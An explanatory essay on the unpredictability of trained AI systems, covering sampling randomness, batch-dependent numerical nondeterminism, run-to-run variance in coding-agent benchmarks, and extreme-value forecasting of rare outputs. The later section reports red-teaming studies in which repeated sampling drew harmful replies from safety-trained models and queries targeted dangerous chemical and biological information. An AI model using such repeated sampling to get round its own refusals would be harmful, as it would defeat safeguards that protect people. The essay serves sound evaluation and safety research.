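# Why trained AI systems are hard to predict: five sources and what can reduce each

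## What it means for a trained AI system to be unpredictable

A trained AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and much of the software in self-driving cars are trained systems. The people who build such a system can read every number inside it and run it as often as they like, but they often cannot predict what it will do. This is partly due to chance, but much of the difficulty comes from several kinds of ignorance, and removing one kind can leave the others in place.

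### From training to output

Most of these systems are built with deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network an example, scores the output, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the output would have scored better. For a large general-purpose model, this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. No one writes the weights by hand or chooses the patterns they encode.

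When training ends, the weights stop changing and the model becomes a fixed mathematical function, so the same input produces the same output. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text. The function then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

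Suppose that after some prompt the function gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "perhaps" 0.1. A greedy decoder picks "yes" every time. A sampling decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if the number falls below 0.6, "no" if it falls between 0.6 and 0.9, and "perhaps" otherwise. (A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero the decoder always picks the most likely token.) *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the decoder as a function with two inputs, the list of probabilities and the random number, so chance enters only through the random number. That number is rarely random in a strict sense, because computers usually produce it with a deterministic procedure that starts from a "seed" such as the time of day. As *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out, anyone who knew the seed and the procedure could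 predict every draw.

Greedy decoding involves no random draw. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), its output is deterministic as long as the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment all stay fixed. The numerical environment matters because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on how the machine arranges the computation. Two identical requests can therefore produce different text, an effect called numerical nondeterminism.

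### Unpredictable to whom, about what, how far ahead

Calling a system unpredictable is incomplete without saying who is predicting, what they are trying to predict, and how far ahead. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) builds these details into a definition, starting from an imaginary case in which six systems, A to F, drive cars on roads that differ in how winding and how foggy they are. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%. A's failures depend in a simple way on how winding the road is, and B's on the fog. Predicting C's and D's failures requires both facts. E and F fail in patterns that no simple rule captures, if there are patterns at all. A passenger about to cross the mountains in fog wants to know whether this trip will go well. The 62.5% average gives her little help because it is the same for every car, but if B is driving, somebody can use the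 fog to predict how her trip will go.

The definition runs as follows. Take a family of predictors F with a budget b, a cap on the data, computing power or features that each may use. Each predictor p̂ receives the history H of the systems, users and tasks up to time t. It then assigns probabilities to the possible values of V at time t + h, where V is a "validity indicator" such as safety or correctness. A scoring rule S penalises the forecast according to how far it lay from the value v that actually came about. Unpredictability, Q, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve:

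Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V at t + h | H), v ) ]

If the family contains only simple curves in one feature, Q is low for cars A and B and higher for C and D. If the family allows two features, Q drops for C and D, even though the cars haven't changed.

The same thing happens with real systems. Burnell and colleagues (2022), whose results Zhou and colleagues report, tried to forecast which agents would succeed at which navigation tasks in a contest called the AnimalAI Olympics. They scored forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (the Brier score, where 0 is perfect). Always predicting the most common result scored 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the probability scored 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A predictive model that also used the features of each task scored 0.148. All of the improvement came from changes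 to the predictor.

The predictor may be a person, a separate program, or the system itself, through its own estimate of confidence. In an experiment on four GPT-3 language models, the models' own estimates were somewhat better than those of a small separate program (0.096 against 0.125 for the largest model, where lower is better). But the separate program could make its forecast before anyone ran the large model. By rejecting tasks it gave less than a 1% chance of success, it avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. People's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted a language model's errors rather well, but people made poor use of this when they had to spot the errors.

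Predictability depends just as much on what one is trying to predict, which can be the exact output, the spread of possible outputs, or only the outcome, such as whether an answer is right. Either the output or the outcome can be predictable when the other is not. A program that gives every picture the same label has a perfectly predictable output, but to predict where it will be wrong, one has to solve the labelling problem oneself. A client who asks for a marketing speech, by contrast, hopes for wording that nobody expected and wants to know only whether the speech will offend and whether it will sell. Zhou and colleagues care mainly about outcomes, because people often turn to AI for outputs they could not have produced themselves.

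The last term is the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays useful given how precisely the predictor knows the starting conditions. In the definition, h is how far ahead a particular forecast must reach. It is close to zero for a filter that checks whether a prompt will draw out an unsafe answer, and large for a company deciding whether to train a larger model. A distant target is not always harder to predict if it is coarse enough. For example, the average error of a language model that has not yet been trained follows a fairly regular curve in the amount of computing power, data and weights used. Forecasts of such a model's performance on single questions are much less developed.

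### Two coins

Whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on its source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual division. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much the predictor knows about the process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's ignorance and shrinks as the predictor learns more. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but any Swahili speaker knows it.

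Two coins illustrate the difference between randomness and lack of knowledge. One is known to be fair. The other is a trick coin with two identical faces, equally likely to be both heads or both tails. Before any toss, the right forecast for each coin is a 50% chance of heads. Suppose each coin is tossed once and both land heads. The forecast for the fair coin is still 50%, but for the trick coin it is now 100% on every later toss.

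*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same pair of coins to show that forecasts of several tosses can distinguish these two states of knowledge, but forecasts of a single toss cannot. Before the first toss, the chance of three heads in a row is 1/8 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the trick coin.

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, turns the division into arithmetic. Write Y = 1 for heads and Y = 0 for tails, and let θ be the coin's own probability of heads, which the predictor may or may not know. Then

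Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|θ)] + Var(E[Y|θ])

The aleatoric part, E[Var(Y|θ)], is the average variance that would remain if the predictor knew θ. The epistemic part, Var(E[Y|θ]), is the variance that comes from not knowing θ. For a yes-or-no outcome, these become E[θ(1 − θ)] and Var(θ). *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) proposes them as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning.

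For the fair coin, θ is known to be 1/2, so the aleatoric part is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the epistemic part is 0. For the trick coin, θ is either 0 or 1. Both values make θ(1 − θ) = 0, so the aleatoric part is 0. Both are also 1/2 away from the average of θ, so the epistemic part is (1/2)² = 1/4. Most real cases have both parts, as does a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten when nobody has said which side.

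| Coin | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total | Total after one toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trick | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | about 0.15 |

More tosses of the lopsided coin bring its total down towards 0.09 but no further. Zhou and colleagues' framework has the same kind of lower limit. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even the best possible predictor has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever its budget.

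The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic makes it look. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could forecast how it lands better than chance. Uncertainty that was aleatoric for an ordinary onlooker is then epistemic. The paper concludes that epistemic uncertainty is whatever the available experiments can reduce, so "irreducible" always means irreducible for a particular predictor, equipment, target and horizon.

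More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In his construction, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the question concerns another region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about that bit, while one observation from the second reveals it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

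### Five sources

For a trained AI system, at least five things can stand between a predictor and a good forecast.

- Sampling randomness is the variation that arises because the decoder picks each token at random from the probabilities that the model has computed. Fixing the draw removes it, whether by always taking the likeliest token or by reusing a known seed.
- In a chaotic environment tiny differences grow, exponentially on average, under rules that contain no randomness (the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast). Exact knowledge of the starting state would remove the uncertainty, and anything short of exact knowledge limits the horizon.
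- Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. It disappears if the system stays within familiar situations.
- The learned internals, meaning the weights and the internal activity that training produced, are open to inspection but hard to read. A predictor who understood them could work out what the system will do in cases that nobody has tried.
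- A capability gap exists where the system is better at a task than the person or program predicting or checking it. What closes it is a more capable predictor.

The sources can combine in any way. Suppose that a language model steers a delivery robot. The decoder draws an unlikely token, so the robot waits half a second longer at a kerb. Because of the traffic, that delay changes the robot's route, and the new route leads through roadworks of a kind that never came up in training. Fixing the random draw would make the decoder's choice repeatable, but it would not show how the robot copes with roadworks. Repeated runs help a little to sort such cases, since errors that scatter from run to run (variance) have a different origin from errors that recur (bias).

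### Removal by knowledge and removal by redesign

Measuring the starting state, understanding the weights and finding a better predictor all add to what people know without changing the system. Fixing the random draw and keeping to familiar situations change the system or how people use it. The difference matters most for chance. No predictor, however well informed, can foresee a truly random draw, so the uncertainty is irreducible for a user who can't change the system. But whoever controls the decoder, such as the designer, can remove that uncertainty by switching off the random draw.

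The same approach works outside language models. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, points out that more data of the same kind will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but reformulating the problem can, for example by measuring an additional feature of each case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up. Greedy decoding has a drawback too, since it can make text repetitive. It removes the randomness, but as with the trick coin, someone who has not yet run the model still does not know the output.

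The coin example illustrates three kinds of remedy. One is testing, which means running the system and recording what it does, like tossing the coin. Testing is the most direct way to learn how often a system fails in situations like the ones tested. But Young's result shows that if only a small share η of the test cases comes from the region that matters, a tester needs on the order of 1/η cases to learn anything about that region. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that testing also assumes nobody swaps the coin between the tosses and the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be.

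Interpretability methods examine a model's internals to find out what it computes. With the trick coin, this would mean turning it over to look at both faces, which answers the question without a toss. Researchers can so far do this only partly for large models, and the same report lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the main technical obstacles to managing risk.

Design changes the system, or the conditions in which people run it, so that there is less to predict. People can switch off the draw, for example, or keep the system within what Zhou and colleagues call a validity envelope, the range of conditions in which a predictor can reliably forecast good results. For car B, that means not driving it in fog. But predictability is only worth having alongside performance, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. In the AnimalAI contest, the agent Sparklemotion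 was more accurate than another agent, Juohmaru, but much harder to predict, and Zhou and colleagues accept that someone might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

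## Sampling randomness: one question, 1,000 runs, 80 answers

Sampling randomness should be the easiest of the five sources to remove, because designers add it on purpose and can switch it off. Even with it off, a language model often gives different answers to the same question because of numerical nondeterminism. Engineers can now largely eliminate that nondeterminism, but doing so slows the model somewhat.

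### From scores to a draw

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities p, using the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. These add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles every score. The exponentials become 54.6, 7.39 and 1.22, and the top token's probability rises to 86%.

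| Temperature | Score 2.0 | Score 1.0 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the highest score.

Many systems also have a setting called top-p that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Clubic's *Pourquoi une IA ne répond jamais deux fois pareil*, an explainer in French, uses the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the…", with "sofa" at 40%, "rug" at 30%, "bed" at 20% and thousands of other tokens sharing the remaining 10%. With top-p at 0.9, the decoder keeps only those three words and rescales them to about 44%, 33% and 22%.

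The model computes the probability of each possible next token, so the spread for a single token is known before the draw. The spread of whole answers is much harder to work out, especially the probability of rare ones. Reusing a seed makes the draw repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, does this. SGLang adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly its softmax probability of being picked. Because SGLang derives the noise from the seed, the same input and seed give the same token at any temperature.

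This works only if the scores themselves repeat, which companies that sell access to models don't promise. OpenAI's developer guide *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says outputs will "mostly" be identical when the seed, the settings and an identifier for the server's configuration all match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* says some variation is not uncommon even then.

Some models don't let customers lower the temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default. A GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

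Setting the temperature to zero, where that option is available, means that no random number is used to choose the output, so a thousand identical requests should all return the same answer.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. They set the temperature to zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

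All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. His birthplace came next, and at token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct answers, so at least 72 must have come from the "Queens, New York" group, whose answers diverged later.

Forks like these are expected when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, because an error in a late decimal place can change which one ranks higher. Such a small error makes no difference when one token is well ahead. The model generates each token from all the text before it, so after a swap, everything that follows may change too.

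### Rounding and server load

The tiny errors come from rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that kept only three could store 1,230 and 23.4 exactly, but it would have to round their sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250.

If it adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same thing happens with each remaining 4, so its total is 1,000. If it adds in pairs instead, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000 and 4 + 4 is 8, so its total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The true sum is 1,012. Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. When He and colleagues took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

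That explains how answers could differ. The following four steps explain why a server would add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next.

1. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The chip carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel, and fast kernels divide up the work according to the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give the example of a chip with two cores that has to add up rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, each core adds half of it and the kernel combines the halves. If there are four rows, both cores are busy anyway, so each adds whole rows from left to right.
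3. The same row can therefore have two different sums. On the three-digit computer, the row 1,000, 4, 4, 4 would come to 1,010 alone and 1,000 in a batch of four.
4. The difference passes through the model's later layers to the scores, where it can tip a near-tie.

The other users' words never enter the calculation. How many requests there are is enough to change the answer.

Many engineers instead blamed the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers. The chip runs thousands of calculations at once, and its cores don't always finish in the same order. If each core added its result to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would vary. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some kernels work this way, but the calculation that produces a language model's scores typically uses none of them. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a graphics chip 1,000 times and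 got the same result every time. But the result for a single row changed when the lab multiplied it as part of a 2,048-row matrix instead of alone. The lab concludes that ordinary processors would have the same problem, since they also serve varying numbers of users.

The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. In principle, an operator who recorded every batch could reproduce the 1,000 Feynman answers. The variation looks random to the person who typed the question because they don't know what other requests the server was processing.

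Like batch size, a server's cache is a hidden input. The cache stores intermediate results so that the server doesn't have to process the same text twice when two prompts begin with it. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) tested the cache's effect on an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps using software tools. She sent requests one at a time to rule out batching, and kept the seed and the order of requests fixed. Turning the cache on changed the agent's course in 36.2% of 80 episodes when the weights were stored at 16-bit precision, and in 75.0% at the coarser 4-bit precision. With the cache off, none of 800 repeated episodes differed. The outputs also repeated when she restored the cache to the same state before each run, but the cache's state is not part of a request, and servers don't reset it by default.

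### The repair and its price

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. He and colleagues call kernels that do this batch-invariant. They had to rewrite three operations, and the hardest was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. A fast attention kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when it needs four cores, and into a different number of groups when it needs more or fewer. The batch-invariant version fixes the group size instead, so it always divides these 1,000 tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

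With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate test, a smaller model on one chip produced 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each, which took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds on the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the ordinary server. Later the same month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

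Estimates from 2026 of how much deterministic serving slows a system vary widely. Zhao and colleagues tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, and found that it could cut throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by up to 74%. In one test with realistic traffic, generating the answers took 37 seconds in the ordinary mode and 124 in the batch-invariant mode. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 required deterministic output, throughput for all 11 fell by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) puts the added delay of its own deterministic system at about 1.8%. These figures come from different models, loads and baselines, and each comes from a team promoting its own system, so none is a general estimate of the slowdown.

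Two of these teams avoid batch-invariant kernels for most of the work. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to 256 places with dummy entries so that its shape never changes. This was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes computation on a quiet server, where most of the 256 places are empty. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then rechecks it with the additions in a fixed order and discards any tokens that fail the check. The extra computation is proportional to the number of requests that need repeatable answers.

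Making a model's outputs exactly reproducible can also help developers with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a training program adjusts its weights according to how good they were. If the program that generates the answers and the training program round numbers differently, the training program works from slightly wrong probabilities. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch caused the model's reward to collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced exactly matching results, although a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

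The fix is also incomplete. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores from vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes while varying the batch size, how the server divided long prompts, and the use of the cache. This is a strict test, because scores can differ in the last digit without changing any words in the output. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, every deterministic mode tested failed some. With its default attention kernel, vLLM's mode matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 that varied how the server divided the prompt. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that it is deterministic under stated assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than vLLM's ordinary mode.

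### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

The difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" hardly matters in an answer about Feynman, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, so a single changed word can decide whether it succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how often this happens in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check the agent's repair. They ran three models with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, and each combination attempted every problem ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

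Developers usually run such a test once and publish the score. Across the ten repetitions, the gap between an agent's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new model that beats its predecessor by two or three points on one run may therefore be no better at all. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs, n, that each agent needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

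Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run, and Δ is the size of the improvement to detect. The constants are for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting a two-point improvement needs 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement needs 36.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of a model with a set of tools. Compared with the recommended temperature, it was higher in four pairings and the same in two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance, but the standard deviation should have fallen if the deliberate random draw were the main cause of the variation.

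What temperature zero did was postpone the first difference. For the model DeepSWE-preview with the simpler set of tools, two runs typically parted at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Both are very early in a run of that length, which probably explains why the scores vary as much as before: once two runs have separated, it makes little difference whether they did so at the fifth token or the fifty-sixth. (Some researchers study text generation as a chaotic process for this reason.)

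A small difference between two runs can lead to very different results. In one example, the model Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature zero on the task of adding a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. It produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning both times. Then it proposed searching for the class in one run and checking Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it went straight to a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the problem.

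An average success rate doesn't show how common such reversals are. DeepSWE-preview, with the larger set of tools and at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4% of problems on a single try. Averaged over all the problems, its chance of solving a problem at least once in five tries was 52.9%, and its chance of solving it all five times was 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the chance that five tries include both a success and a failure. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the two figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, so the chance of mixed results was lower, but still 27.1%.

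Variation between runs can be useful because an agent that fails once may succeed on another try. The largest gain from allowing five tries instead of one, 24.9 points, came at temperature zero, even though repeated tries should in theory be identical there. Temperature zero (greedy decoding) can also lower the success rate. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler tools solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, although temperature made no significant difference for Devstral-2.

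Bjarnason and colleagues did not separate server effects from other possible causes, such as the timing of the tools. Patodiya's experiment suggests that the server can cause nearly all of the variation between runs, since her agents behaved identically from run to run after she removed batching and caching. But she used a different, smaller set of tasks.

### What thirty repetitions can and cannot show

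In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of variation by elimination. On GPT-4.1 Nano, they compared 10 reasoning strategies, which are procedures for working through a problem, such as exploring several partial solutions and keeping the best. Separately, they compared 12 models that answered directly, without a strategy. They ran each strategy and each model 30 times on six sets of tasks, then changed one suspected cause at a time.

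| Change | Effect on average score | Effect on variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.35 or 0.7 | Marginal | None |
| Clearer prompts and better reading of answers | Higher | None |
| Exact scoring of partial solutions | Higher | Lower |
| More reasoning effort | No reliable gain | None |

Only one change by Potatmitis and colleagues reduced variation. It applied to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The search strategies normally make a rough estimate of how promising each partial solution is. Potatmitis and colleagues replaced this estimate with a correct one, so scoring errors no longer sent the search down different paths.

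Potatmitis and colleagues conclude from the temperature test that the random choice of tokens does not fully explain the instability, which they call an inherent property of reasoning systems. The first conclusion fits the Feynman experiment well. Temperature zero makes the rule for choosing a token deterministic, but the scores it compares still depend on how busy the server is. Potatmitis and colleagues used models through commercial services, where they could not control the batches, and they list batching among the causes they did not test. Some of their strategies also involve random choices beyond the choice of tokens.

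The word "inherent" is harder to defend. When He and colleagues fixed the order of the additions, all the variation in their test disappeared, because it had come from the server rather than the model. We don't yet know whether the same would happen with long reasoning strategies. Finding out would require rerunning ReasonBENCH on a deterministic server, with a seed for every random choice a strategy makes.

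Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the total variation in scores among its possible sources, including the difficulty of the question and the choice of system. Which of the 30 runs a score came from accounted for only 1.2% of the variation when they compared strategies and 0.6% when they compared models. Answers can still change substantially from run to run, because these percentages are shares of a total that includes differences between questions and systems.

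That would be a mistake, because this figure measures only whether a whole run was better or worse than the others. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and has an even chance of getting each one right, independently of the rest. Its results on single questions are as unstable as they can be, but the successes and failures largely cancel out, and most runs score between 40 and 60. The variance of a single result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the variance of the average over 100 questions is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, so the "repeat effect" would be about 1%.

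The part that the analysis leaves unexplained, 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models, includes the changes in individual answers. Some of it may come from the marking instead of the systems, because another language model marked the answers on one set of tasks and its marks may have varied too. These figures don't measure how much of a model's total error comes from such variation rather than from mistakes it makes every time.

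### What determinism leaves

If the server adds numbers in a fixed order, the cache makes no difference, and either the temperature is zero or the seed is known, the same input gives the same output every time. Anyone who has already run the model on that input then knows what it will output, as long as the weights, software and hardware stay the same.

But even a deterministic model's output is unknown before the first run, and the most practical way to find it out is to run the model. A deterministic system is predictable only if someone can work out its output in advance. Determinism also doesn't make an answer correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that returned zero for every score would pass their test perfectly.

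Repeatable output can hide how close a model came to giving a different answer. In the Feynman experiment, the 992-to-8 split indicated that the model's scores for two tokens were nearly equal. On the repaired server all 1,000 answers agree, so a tester who looked only at the text couldn't tell that the choice was close. The scores are still nearly equal, and some other small change could alter which token the model picks.

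The most likely such change is in the prompt. A deterministic server treats a question with an extra space as a new input, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether its answer will match the old one. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes that don't affect the meaning, such as changes to spacing, punctuation, capitalization or the order of examples, substantially shifted models' performance. A tester who has seen the answer to one wording therefore knows how the model will answer that exact wording, but has to run the model again to find out how it answers another.

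## Rare outputs: forecasting 90,000 queries from 900

A tester can run a model on many differently worded prompts and count the failures, rather than predict each answer. If the failure rate is stable, a small test is evidence about a much larger number of uses. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the failure is and how closely the test resembles real use.

### What a clean test rules out

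Suppose a developer draws 1,000 queries independently from the kinds of things users ask, runs the model once on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. At p = 0.1% that chance is 37%, so a model that fails once in a thousand uses would often pass the test. At p = 0.3% the chance drops to 5%, the usual statistical cutoff. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

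The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so pushing it down to one in a million takes about three million of them. Even that rate may not be low enough. People send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out. The chance that a one-in-a-million failure appears at least once in a million uses is

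1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The average number of failures in a million uses is exactly one, but some millions contain two or three and 37% contain none.

### Elicitation probability

Counting failures is wasteful because each answer yields only a yes or a no. A query that fails once in a hundred tries and one that fails once in a billion will both usually pass a single try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish such queries by their elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, the tester can calculate the elicitation probability exactly by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the sentence's tokens.

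Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one greedy answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each, 74.0% drew at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A language model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make most requests appear to draw a harmful reply. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so a false-alarm rate that high is unlikely.

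Elicitation probabilities differ between queries by many orders of magnitude. One query with a probability of 1% contributes as many expected failures as 10,000 queries with a probability of one in a million. Most of the risk therefore usually sits with the few worst queries, and Jones and colleagues try to forecast how bad those will be. (There are exceptions. They also found that a great many small probabilities can add up to a high overall risk when no single query is dangerous.)

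### Extending the tail

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The worst of 90,000 queries should have a probability of roughly Q(90,000), but a test with 900 queries contains no such query. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maxima of large samples follow one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

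Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. For the score ψ(n) that one query in n exceeds, this means

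ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b

where a is negative. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the result back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and the worst has a probability of one in 10,000. The line in this example runs through only these two points, which keeps the arithmetic short.

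| One query in | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Every tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which divides −ln p by 1.5. A developer who ran these 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures, yet the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about once in 60 tries. If the line held for all 100,000 queries, the ten worst would account for slightly more than half of the expected failures and the hundred worst for about 90%.

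Jones and colleagues assume that the line is straight. They support this assumption with an analogy to the regular curves that describe how language models improve with training, and then test it against data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to draw out information about that substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, meaning the models before post-training. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then compared the forecast with the true value. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

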